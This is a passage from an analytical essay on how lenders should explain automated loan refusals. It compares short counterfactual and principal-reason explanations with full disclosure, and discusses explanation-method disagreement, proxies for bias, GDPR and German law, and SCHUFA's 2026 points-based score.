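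Larger experiments show more clearly that complexity makes models harder to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 participants models that researchers usually consider easy to interpret. Participants had to work out a model's prediction from the inputs, or say how a known prediction would change if the inputs changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations they had to follow grew. A refused applicant who received a scoring formula would face something close to the second task, so the formula may not be enough, even if a developer would consider it short.

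*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018; final version 2021) varied the number of features in a model and whether participants could see how it worked, while keeping its predictions the same. The final version reported that participants who could see how a model with few features worked were best at predicting its output. But participants who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

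This result weakens the case for full disclosure as a way of finding errors, but it does not settle whether full disclosure helps applicants find them. The participants were estimating apartment prices and had no special knowledge of the apartments, whereas a refused applicant knows the facts of her own life. If the lender lists a default on a loan she never took out, she can tell that something is wrong without understanding the model.

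Readers could also influence what an explanation contains. *Selective Explanations* (2023), by Lai and colleagues, tested explanations that showed only the parts of a model's reasoning that matched the recipient's preferences. Participants gave their own input in one experiment, and a panel of similar people provided it in the other. The selective explanations showed promise in making people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though the researchers attributed part of the benefit to the chance to give input. These participants were making decisions with an AI's help. But if a model has refused someone, an explanation that matched her preferences could leave out a cause she did not expect.

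### What do people want to hear about a refused loan?

People generally like full explanations, but loans are an exception. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed answers collected from 698 Americans in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation, and then ranked six explanations of the decision. One described all the causes, while others compared the person with somebody who had got the opposite result or described what would have had to be different for the result to change.

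Across all the scenarios, participants ranked the complete explanation highest overall and for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust. Counterfactual explanations came second to last for sufficiency and understandability. In the loan scenario, however, participants liked the complete explanation less than in the others. They most liked the counterfactual explanation, which told the person what job and income would have led to approval, and the comparison with a successful applicant.

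This is some of the best evidence that a refused borrower wants a short explanation, but the participants were imagining a refusal and ranking written explanations. They also liked explanations that confirmed what they already believed. In comments on the loan scenario, participants cited employment 17 times and income 17 times as reasons for their preferences, and one wrote that "income matters". If a lender's model relied on a less obvious factor, people might rank an equally good explanation lower.

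People may also like one kind of explanation but understand another better. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications with an AI's help. Those who received counterfactual explanations, which state what would reverse the decision, reported understanding them less well than those who received feature-based explanations, and the difference was statistically significant. Counterfactuals may be less useful to an assessor, who has to judge whether the AI is right about somebody else, than to the borrower.

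A short explanation can also tell a borrower what would not have helped. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) had people judge which of two messages about a loan decision was more useful to the customer. In one pair, the bank told a customer, Cora, that it would have rejected her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. The longer message added that the reason was her age, 57. According to the paper's title, people prefer elaborated explanations like this one.

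A message like this could help the refused applicant in the example: "Even with a longer credit history, we would have refused you, because you have payment defaults on file." A few extra words can also add a lot to Cora's message, because the short version hides that her age counted, which might matter more to her than the size of the loan.

### Improving the next application or contesting this one

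Whether a short explanation is enough depends on what the person wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) adds that the two start from opposite assumptions. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right to expect her not to repay and wants to become someone who would, while one who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid.

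The table applies the distinction to four things that the lender could truthfully tell the applicant with two defaults.

| What the lender writes | For her next application | For contesting this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "You have payment defaults on file." | She may think that clearing one is enough | She can check whether the records are correct |
| "With no defaults on file, you would have got the loan." | She knows what has to change | She knows that correcting only one record will not reverse the decision |
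| "Even with a longer history, we would have refused you." | She knows which effort would be wasted | She does not learn which records to check |
| "Your defaults cost you 50 points each and your short history 20." | She may expect too much from clearing one default | She can check all three items, but may overestimate what correcting one would achieve |

The second message is the most useful for her next application, and it is hardly longer than the first. It is also a good start for contesting the decision if she thinks the lender's records are wrong. If she thinks the rule itself is unfair, none of the four messages is enough, because she would also need to know how the lender treats other people and why a default counts so heavily.

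Good advice about the next application requires more than picking the factors that contributed most to the decision. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example of a refusal letter that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from the figures of a separate credit model. The credit model had estimated the risk at 70 per cent, above the approval limit of 25 per cent. The letter named the 48-month term as the strongest reason, compared it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and advised the customer to ask for a much shorter loan.

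The researchers rated the letter as fully faithful, because it reported the factors' values, directions and ranking correctly and covered the three with the largest SHAP contributions. But a large contribution does not prove that changing the factor will help, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows. To support the advice, someone would have to rerun the credit model with an 18-month term. A shorter term for the same amount would also raise the monthly payments, which the customer might not be able to afford.

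Researchers have rarely tested whether such advice works for the people who receive it. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, in which only 21 per cent of studies of counterfactual methods included user tests and only 7 per cent used them to compare methods. The title of a more recent user study by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, suggests that the field's usual choice may not perform best in such comparisons.

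People may also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests for this. Participants see a chart of what affected the score of someone applying for a higher credit limit, such as Emily, whom the system declined with a score of 36. They then say whether the chart contains enough information to answer particular questions about the result. Someone who can recite the three largest factors might still fail this test, for example by assuming that the chart shows what would happen if the applicant paid off a debt.

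Experimenters have studied contesting decisions less than preference and understanding, and lawyers set a fairly demanding standard for it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR, concludes that a person who wants to contest a decision must understand how the model works and why it reached that result. The study adds that someone with a favourable decision may also want to check that it was lawful, fair and accurate, which takes a clear and complete explanation. A borrower whose loan the bank approved at a high interest rate would be in that position, and a sentence about what would have changed the approval to a refusal would be of little use to her.

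## What can a short explanation hide, and what does full disclosure cost?

Someone has to decide what a short explanation leaves out. When a lender refuses a loan, the lender normally decides, even though the applicant may want to challenge the refusal. This control matters more because several short explanations are often true, and the lender can choose among them. Full disclosure would take away much of that choice. Companies object that it would burden them too much, but the evidence is much stronger for some burdens than for others.

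### The lender chooses the reasons

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it as well as possible. A bank that has refused a customer is in a different position, because the customer may use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank has no incentive to reveal how its system really works, which is a little too strong, since a bank may want to keep the customer or fear the regulator. Still, a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and cannot test it, whereas people learn to trust a human expert over repeated dealings.

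Even an honest lender has to make choices that affect the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that both kinds of short explanation rest on four easily overlooked assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do | Someone told to raise her income takes a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment and leads to another refusal |
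| The data show how to compare changes in different factors | One lender treats $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the job and another treats $10,000 that way, so they recommend different changes |
| The factor matters only for this decision | Staying in a job to qualify for credit costs someone the better health insurance that a new job offers |
| The model stays the same, always moves in one direction and answers only yes or no | The lender retrains the model before she reapplies, or two to four years in a job count in her favour and five years count against her |

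The last assumption also hides a decision about the interest rate. To tell an applicant what would have got her the loan, the lender has to pick a rate for that loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could pick the rate that earns it the most. The applicant might then work towards an expensive loan without finding out that a cheaper one had different requirements.

A lender could tailor its advice better if it collected information about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. People tell their lawyers such things, but a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest and a lender does not. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a similar duty for companies that explain their decisions. At a minimum, they want companies to disclose how they select the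 reasons they give. That would take little effort, and it is hard to see a good objection to it.

### How many true explanations are there?

Bordt and colleagues counted the counterfactual explanations for people in the German Credit dataset, which has 20 factors. With a common type of opaque model, each person had more than 100. Some of these probably differ very little or require impossible changes, but a lender that sends only one can still choose from many. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which first proposed the method, acknowledges that many such explanations are possible and says that a diverse set will often be more informative than the single closest one.

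Attribution methods leave the explainer a similar choice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

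Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods in pairs on several datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, and had only seven factors. When the methods explained a neural network trained on these data, ten of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data. Two pairs of closely related methods, however, consistently gave similar results.

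The data scientists had no good way to settle these disagreements. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Some measure how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's data, while others compare her with a reference case. As her two sets of Shapley values showed, conflicting figures can both be correct. This weakens her position, because she can't show that the lender was wrong to choose one of them. According to Bordt and colleagues, an outside examiner can rule out unreasonable methods but can't identify a single correct one. They also note that other researchers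 have repeatedly shown that the provider of an explanation can make a biased model look unbiased.

The same thing happens with the reasons in American refusal letters. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a case in which the leading factor changed when the applicant was compared with successful applicants whose payment histories were more similar. The use of revolving credit, such as credit cards, then contributed most. A lender could truthfully have given either this or the original leading factor as the first reason.

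Lawmakers could narrow the choice by specifying whom a rejected applicant should be compared with. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a refusal letter should compare her with somebody close to the approval line, because she wants to know where she fell short of it. They examined a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure allows this comparison, but the researchers' example uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Compared with that profile, an applicant may seem to have weaknesses that many successful borrowers share.

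*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another approach, which is to train the model so that explanation methods disagree less about it. A lender might then have fewer conflicting lists to choose from, but methods that agree can still all miss the same factor.

### What can a short list miss?

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of an error that a short list would hide. A lender's model scores an applicant's risk, with higher scores meaning more risk. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 together, but neither adds anything alone. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally and assigns 2 to each.

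| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. If the lender had wrong data on her use of credit, she would have no reason to check it, although correcting that data would help her more than correcting either listed factor.

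Ranking the factors by the last column would solve her problem but not everyone's. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking would leave out both factors when either one alone is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the applicant's two defaults. It seems unlikely that any rule for picking a few factors will always include the one that is wrong, but a list of all the data used would.

A short list also works badly when no factor is important on its own. Suppose another lender starts everyone at 600 points, takes off 4 points for each of 20 minor blemishes and refuses anyone below 550. An applicant with all 20 blemishes scores 520. The lender could name any four as its principal reasons, which allows 4,845 different lists. Every list would be true but equally unhelpful, because correcting four blemishes would raise her score only to 536, and she needs to correct eight to avoid refusal.

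The most serious omission may be a proxy, a factor that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations favour whatever is easiest to change. Such explanations could therefore hide that a decision depended largely on something the person cannot change, and even lead her to believe that she controlled the outcome.

A longer list may not reveal a proxy either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether borrowers would repay on time, with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw the borrower's gender. Others saw the borrower's university instead, and the model was biased against applicants from women's colleges. Some participants in each group also saw how much each factor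 had contributed to the model's prediction.

These explanations helped people notice the bias when the factor was gender, but not when it was the university. In both cases they also made people more likely to go along with the biased predictions. In the university case, participants noticed the unfairness more often and made fairer predictions when they were told that the model was biased and how strongly each university was associated with gender. The participants were assessing strangers. A woman who had attended one of these colleges might well spot the connection herself, but someone assessed through a less obvious proxy would need to know about the correlation as well as the factor.

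Lenders may already have some of this information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well a factor can act as a proxy, reports that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". An applicant who suspects discrimination would probably learn more from such a list than from being told how much each factor contributed to the decision about her.

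Some researchers think that attributions can expose bias that other tests miss. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) examined models that had passed three standard fairness tests and found that they relied heavily on age, education and marital status. The impact of age also differed markedly between women and men. The paper treats this as proof of hidden bias, but it is better described as a reason to investigate, because a factor can affect two groups differently for a legitimate reason, and attributions alone can't show whether that is the case.

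Retraining can also change an audit's result by changing the ranking of correlated factors. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, an auditor finds postcode ranked third and suspects discrimination, but after retraining, postcode could drop to eighth and income could rank third. They calculate that for such pairs, audits of two separately trained models will reach opposite conclusions about half the time. A clean result would therefore offer little assurance to people whom the lender scores with the next version.

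### What would full disclosure cost?

Companies most often object that a full account would give away trade secrets. In the EU, this can no longer justify refusing to explain a decision, because a company can show the protected parts to a court or authority instead. It is harder to establish how much harm disclosure would do, and the Hesse commissioner and the Bayreuth court disagreed about this in SCHUFA's case. Górski reports that courts in several EU countries have balanced companies' interest in secrecy against people's interest in an explanation by letting people learn the main factors but not enough to recalculate their scores.

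Górski also doubts that full disclosure would help much, because even the source code, weights and training data would not tell an ordinary borrower what to do next. That is probably true, but the borrower could give them to a consumer organisation or an expert, as the Vienna court wanted to do in CK's case.

A related worry is that competitors could copy the model. Barocas and colleagues say that giving people many counterfactual explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, could reveal enough to reconstruct the model. They cite a 2016 paper on stealing models through online prediction services, but do not measure the risk in lending.

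The risk of someone copying the model can be large in principle. A logistic regression with 250 inputs has 250 weights and one constant, so anyone who obtained 251 suitable exact scores could calculate all of them. A single refusal letter reveals far less, even if it lists every contribution, because it covers only one person's data. Unlimited access to a testing tool is much riskier than a long letter, though rounding the scores and limiting attempts would make copying harder. Some companies evidently accept the remaining risk, since Barocas and colleagues mention that the American company Credit Karma offers a credit score simulator.

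Applicants might also game the score by changing a factor without becoming any more likely to repay. Barocas and colleagues explain that this is possible because people can often change a factor in ways the lender did not have in mind, but they give no figures on how often applicants do it. The danger must depend on the factor, since an applicant can't easily fake a long credit history but could exaggerate an income that nobody checks.

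The risk that applicants will game the system is also a weak argument for short explanations in particular. "You would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher" is shorter than a full list of each factor's contribution, and much more useful to someone who intends to cheat. A lender worried about gaming would do better to verify the data, or stop using factors that people can fake, than to shorten its explanations.

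Some kinds of disclosure put other people's privacy at risk. A list of the applicant's own data and their contributions to the decision does not identify anyone else, but the lender could expose others by showing her a similar applicant who got the loan, or a year of other customers' scores, as the expert in Vienna proposed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* prefers artificial comparison cases to real ones partly for this reason. Averages over large groups also protect individuals better than single examples do, though they don't let her check whether the lender treated a particular person differently.

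Too much information can also overload people, as the experiments with apartment prices showed. That is a reason to leave some details off the first page of a letter, but it doesn't justify withholding them from someone who asks.

The clearest estimate of the financial cost comes from retail. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) used data from a trial covering 176,961 households, in which a durable-goods retailer mailed out a $10 discount at random. Zhang looked for the most profitable rule that an employee could state in one sentence, with no hidden weights. The best rule with three conditions selected customers by how much they had spent at Christmas and in spring in earlier years. It earned 23 cents (7.5 per cent) less per customer than the best opaque model but 38 cents more than sending the discount to everybody, so it kept a little over 60 per cent of the opaque model's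 gain from targeting.

Zhang applies this to a company with ten million customers, which would lose $2.3 million a month. If the company faced a one in ten chance of a $20 million GDPR penalty, the expected penalty would be $2 million, so it might decide to break the law. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed penalty and on how long the company expects to avoid it. A $10 discount is also unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply.

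The 7.5 per cent is the cost of replacing the model with a simpler rule, so a lender that keeps its model and runs what-if tests avoids it. The figure may not apply to credit, because a lender loses far more on a bad loan than a shop does on a wasted discount, and a simple scoring rule may predict repayment better or worse than Zhang's rule predicted sales. A company that wants a simple rule it can explain should build it directly from the data, which Zhang found more profitable than building an opaque model first and simplifying it afterwards.

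### Does an explanation show that the decision was right?

Two papers from 2026 argue that choosing between full and short explanations is the wrong question, because neither shows whether the decision was right. The first, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, starts from the lender's own principle of lending to people who are likely enough to repay. Someone who contests a refusal has to show that the lender misjudged whether they were likely enough to repay.

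An explanation describes the model, so it can't show by itself that the model is wrong about borrowers. The applicant has to compare it with something she believes about lending. For example, she may learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her belief is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases similar to hers. Most models do, and the refusal could still be correct.

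They identify three kinds of evidence that would give the lender a reason to reverse its decision:

- Other models, trained in the same way and equally accurate, would have approved her.
- Some of her data are wrong, and the correct data would have led to an approval.
- The model did not consider a relevant fact that would have changed the result.

They therefore want lenders to tell people how far equally good models disagree about them, show them the data used, let them test a limited number of other inputs, and accept further evidence. They think the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this already. They admit that these measures would be expensive and might expose company secrets, but argue that without them the right to contest a decision would mean very little. They question whether a lender that can't provide the evidence should automate the decision at all.

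Disagreement among equally good models does not show that a particular refusal was wrong. Suppose a lender trains 20 such models, of which 12 would refuse the applicant and eight would approve her. By their theorem, the lender's training method produces models that get her case wrong at least 40 per cent of the time, assuming her data are correct and these 20 models are typical. But if she really was too risky, the eight approvals were the mistakes. The split is a good reason to have a person review her file, but not to reverse the decision automatically.

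The best reply to the paper is that some of its evidence depends on explanations. An applicant can't find a wrong entry unless the lender tells her which data it used, and she can't show that the entry mattered unless she knows what would have happened without it. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With no defaults on file, you would have got the loan", tells her that. If she can also prove that both defaults belong to somebody else, she has everything she needs. The paper's proofs cover explanations combined with a person's intuitions about lending, and do not rule out combining an explanation with a bank statement.

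The paper also deliberately sets aside ethical objections. If an applicant argues that a lender should not consider where she lives, her case does not depend on whether the model predicted her repayment correctly. She has to show that her address counted, and an accurate explanation would show that. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, but they concede that many real disputes are not like this.

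The second paper is by Górski, whose case for a legal justification rests on three premises:

1. Technical explanations developed from the needs of developers.
2. Borrowers need knowledge that lets them act and protect their interests.
3. The raw output of explanation methods does not give them this knowledge.

Górski compares the lender to a judge. Nobody expects judges to report which neurons fired as they decided a case, but they have to set out the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert also can't just write that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank that relies on a score should explain why the facts and the applicable rules justify a refusal. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require such a justification for automated decisions.

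The third premise holds for a page of unexplained SHAP values, but not for every explanation. A sentence about what would have changed the result gives the borrower something to act on. Górski's argument is more convincing about fairness, since no attribution can show whether the bank was allowed to use a factor such as age.

A lender can also give a good justification for a decision it made for other reasons, as the CV-screening tests showed. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them, but acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. A losing party can appeal against a judge's reasoning, and the judge, unlike a lender, has no stake in the outcome. A borrower therefore still needs to know which factors the model used before she can tell whether the lender's stated reasons were the real ones.

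## Can one duty deliver both a full account and a short explanation?

A refused applicant may want an explanation to understand the decision, contest it, improve her chances next time or find out whether the lender discriminated. No single explanation serves all four purposes well. Lawmakers could therefore require several documents, each for a different use, or push lenders towards models that can be explained fully in a short account. Other proposals try to improve the short explanation by choosing its contents better or letting the applicant ask questions about it.

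### A short letter with the full list behind it

Under a layered duty, the lender sends a short reason with the refusal, gives the full list of factors to anyone who asks, and keeps a complete record for a regulator or court. The GDPR already contains most of these elements, but people have to combine them themselves.

Germany now has something closer to a single layered duty. Section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026, and since then SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa*. The wording appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). On request, a company that calculates such scores must state in clear and plain language:

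- the person's data and the criteria it used
- the weighting of the criteria, and categories of criteria, that influence the score most strongly
- how informative the particular score is
- the scores it calculated and who received them

This single provision requires a complete list in its first item and a selective one in its second. As worded, it also doesn't require people to have lost a contract because of a score, a condition the BGH set for the deeper explanation under the GDPR.

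The explanatory notes are less convincing on plain language. They suggest showing how informative a score is by giving a Gini coefficient, a statistic for how well a model separates people who pay from people who don't. Few borrowers would understand it, and it describes the whole model, not the individual score. The notes also recommend comparing the person's score with those of other parts of the population, which sounds more useful.

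The duty looks cheap to meet, since the Bundestag document puts the total cost of the disclosure rules for the twelve or so affected companies at about €131,000 once and €176,000 a year. Almost all of the estimated cost is for storing the information for a year, because companies had told the government that they already answer such requests. The figures rest on simplified assumptions, but they make it harder to argue that layered explanations are too expensive, at least for scores with few criteria.

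A bigger weakness is that section 37a doesn't require even the short version unless the person asks for it. Many people won't ask. Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood the logic behind it. A layered duty would work better if the short version came with the refusal.

An official decision published by noyb (2025), a privacy organisation based in Vienna, gives a company four weeks to explain a score in one document. The company must state the data, the statistical principles and how each input influences the result, in a form that an average person can understand. That may be possible for a system with a dozen inputs, but for one with hundreds the company would probably need to layer the explanation to comply.

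### Models short enough to show in full

The simple lender in the running example uses a point scorecard, a table with one row per criterion and points for each possible answer. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cutoff. An applicant who has the table and her own data can recalculate her score, so the full account is only as long as the table.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of opaque models with explanations attached. Rudin reasoned that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it would be the same model and could replace the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, who can't tell that theirs is wrong.

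SCHUFA has tried this on a national scale. On 17 March 2026, it introduced a new score that cut about 250 data items to twelve criteria, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA describes it as the first that both individuals and companies see. People can look up their data and score in a free online account, which SCHUFA updates every quarter.

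SCHUFA also publishes how many points each answer earns. It awards up to 264 points in the payment defaults criterion, up to 117 for applying for few accounts and credit cards, and up to 99 in the criterion that counts credit enquiries from outside banking.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264. Settled: 100 at first, 135 after one year, 152 after two |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past twelve months | None: 117. One: 82. Two: 44. Three or more: 0 |
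| Enquiries from outside banking in the past twelve months | None or one: 99. Two: 71. Four or more: 0 |

These rows show things that a list of main reasons would not. Someone who applied for three credit cards at different times in the past year loses 117 points, while someone who settled a default two years ago loses 112. A borrower who finds that absurd can use the figures to object. Unlike a single contribution figure, the rows also show that a person with five card enquiries would gain nothing by having one removed, because everyone with three or more gets zero points.

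People with an unsettled default get no score, so the only thing to explain to them is that the default is still open.

### What the new score leaves unexplained

Publishing the table has not ended the complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes cases collected from advice centres between March and May 2026. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, yet he scored 695. Other people's ratings dropped when SCHUFA changed systems, although their finances had not changed, and they could not find out which factors were responsible. The federation chose striking cases, so the report doesn't show how common such problems are.

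A scorecard shows why someone has 695 points rather than 999, but not why a rating that was "excellent" under the old system became "acceptable" under the new one. To explain that change, SCHUFA would have to explain both systems, and the old one used some 250 items.

Companies may also use information that the person doesn't see in the new score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) summarises research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that banks can already buy a separate mortgage score with other criteria and weights. Business customers can also order extra information from a pool of up to 40 items, such as the number of a person's existing loans. The magazine had welcomed the new score and accepts that a bank must assess a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 consumer loan, but it objects that SCHUFA had promised complete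 transparency. The Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism.

Many companies have not switched. SCHUFA said around 25 per cent of its former industry-score customers were using the new score, and it expected about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. The old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, a consumer may study the points in her new score while the shop that refuses her relies on an old one. A law that rewards simple models has to cover every score used in a decision. Otherwise, companies can publish a simple score and use another to decide.

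### Does a simple model predict less well?

Rudin argues that lenders can use a simple model without giving up accuracy when their data consist of meaningful items such as debts and incomes. Many different models usually perform about equally well on such data, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. The best-known example is a short rule list that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a tool for scoring American defendants. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads it can see that it uses age and sex, which section 37a bans from German scores.

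The evidence for SCHUFA's score is thinner. The company says that its predictions remain highly accurate and that corporate customers have confirmed this in tests. Huertas warns banks that using so few criteria may reduce predictive power and that they may need other data. SCHUFA also reports that 83 per cent of people stay in the same score class, 9 per cent move up and 8 per cent move down. These figures measure agreement with the old score, so they don't show which score predicts better for the 17 per cent who moved.

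Zhang's discount trial showed that a simpler model can perform worse. A bank can measure whether this happens in lending by testing a scorecard and an opaque model on the same past loans. A regulator could reasonably ask for that comparison before accepting that the bank needs the opaque model. Rudin's claim is also about tables of meaningful data, so it offers little help to a lender that wants a computer to read letters.

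### Counterfactual explanations

If the lender keeps an opaque model, it can still find out what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned this into a calculation. Starting from a person's data x, a computer looks for other data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and y′ is the result the person wants. The first term measures how far the model's result for the new data is from y′, and the second measures how far the new data are from the person's real data. The computer raises λ until the result is close enough to y′. This way, the lender can run the model repeatedly to find the smallest change that would have worked.

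The answer depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies among people, so that one euro of income doesn't count as much as one year in a job. They measure variation by the median distance from the median, which is zero for a yes-or-no factor when most people have the same value. In the running example, 70 per cent of applicants have no default, so the formula would divide by zero and the lender has to pick another scale.

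If the search counts each changed item as one step, removing one default takes one step but still leads to a refusal. Removing both takes two steps and leads to an approval, and lengthening her history as well would take three. The search therefore stops at removing both defaults, which is the right answer for her.

Counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to improve her position, though they hide choices about feasibility and cost. They are less useful for contesting a decision, because they describe one alternative rather than the lender's policy. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, point out that people have to infer the rule from examples, whereas an "if … then" statement states it directly. They describe LORE, a method that gives a rule for the case together with changes that would reverse the decision. LORE works only from a model's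 inputs and outputs, so its rule can be wrong and the lender has to check it.

For the refused applicant, the rule would be "We refuse anyone who has a payment default on file." This is as short as the counterfactual, and it commits the lender to refusing everyone with a default. If she finds another customer who had a default and got the loan, she has a reason to complain.

### Leaving out the small factors

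Another way to shorten an explanation is to combine similar factors, as the Bayreuth court ordered for items that make no difference individually, and to leave out factors below a certain size. Section 37a does not specify how many criteria count as influencing a score "most strongly", so companies will decide how many to list. A submission on an earlier draft, published by the Bundestag, proposed disclosing the weights of the five most important criteria. It also proposed that the law define "criteria" and "categories" clearly enough for people to connect the information with something they had done.

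A letter that gave the weights of only five of SCHUFA's twelve criteria would leave out a lot. Someone who lost 20 points on each of the other seven would lose 140 in total, more than she would lose for a default settled two years ago, even though each loss looks trivial on its own.

The lender with 20 minor blemishes worth 4 points each is the extreme case. With a threshold of 5 points, it would name no factor at all to an applicant who scores 520 and needs 550. A better threshold would consider factors together. The lender could leave some out only if both of these statements were true:

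1. Changing all the omitted factors at once would not have altered the decision.
2. Changing all the named factors at once would have altered it.

The lender could then omit at most seven blemishes and would have to name the other 13, because seven are worth 28 points and would bring the applicant only to 548. In the main example, the first condition alone would let the lender mention only one default, since one was enough for the refusal. The second condition requires it to name both. The lender can omit the short history, which serves neither purpose.

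A list of 13 blemishes is long for a letter, but the lender can summarize it: "We refuse anyone with 13 or more of these 20 blemishes, and you have all 20." The applicant would also need the list of all 20 to check whether at least eight are wrong, which would bring her below 13.

No threshold should apply to the list of data used, since even a tiny contribution can point to discrimination.

### Answering her questions

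All these methods require the lender to guess what the applicant wants to know, but in a conversation she can tell the lender. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, describes the "explanation game", an idea developed with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The players work together to improve an explanation over several rounds. The person asking for the explanation sets limits on how much error, complexity and irrelevance she will accept, and any explanation within all three limits is satisfactory for her.

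If the applicant first asks why the lender refused her, the rule about defaults is an accurate answer, and a simple one because it has only one condition. If she then asks why she has 480 points and not 600, the answer has to include her credit history, which makes it slightly more complex. If her third question is about her address, neither answer is relevant, however accurate.

Watson also proposes choosing the reference cases for Shapley values according to what a person wants. In one example, two patients with identical data both want to lower their risk of diabetes, but they receive different figures because one won't eat fewer carbohydrates and the other won't eat less fat. This is sensible for medical advice, but a lender that tailored its figures to each applicant might leave out a cause that the applicant didn't expect. The thesis discusses the danger of confirming what people already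 believe.

The game assumes a cooperative partner. In the German complaints, people who asked SCHUFA specific questions sometimes got a general description of the procedure, or no reply. One man wanted to correct SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. vzbv reports that SCHUFA asked him for an official certificate that he would have had to pay for, and didn't tell him where its own figure came from. A duty to answer therefore needs a deadline and a requirement to address the specific question.

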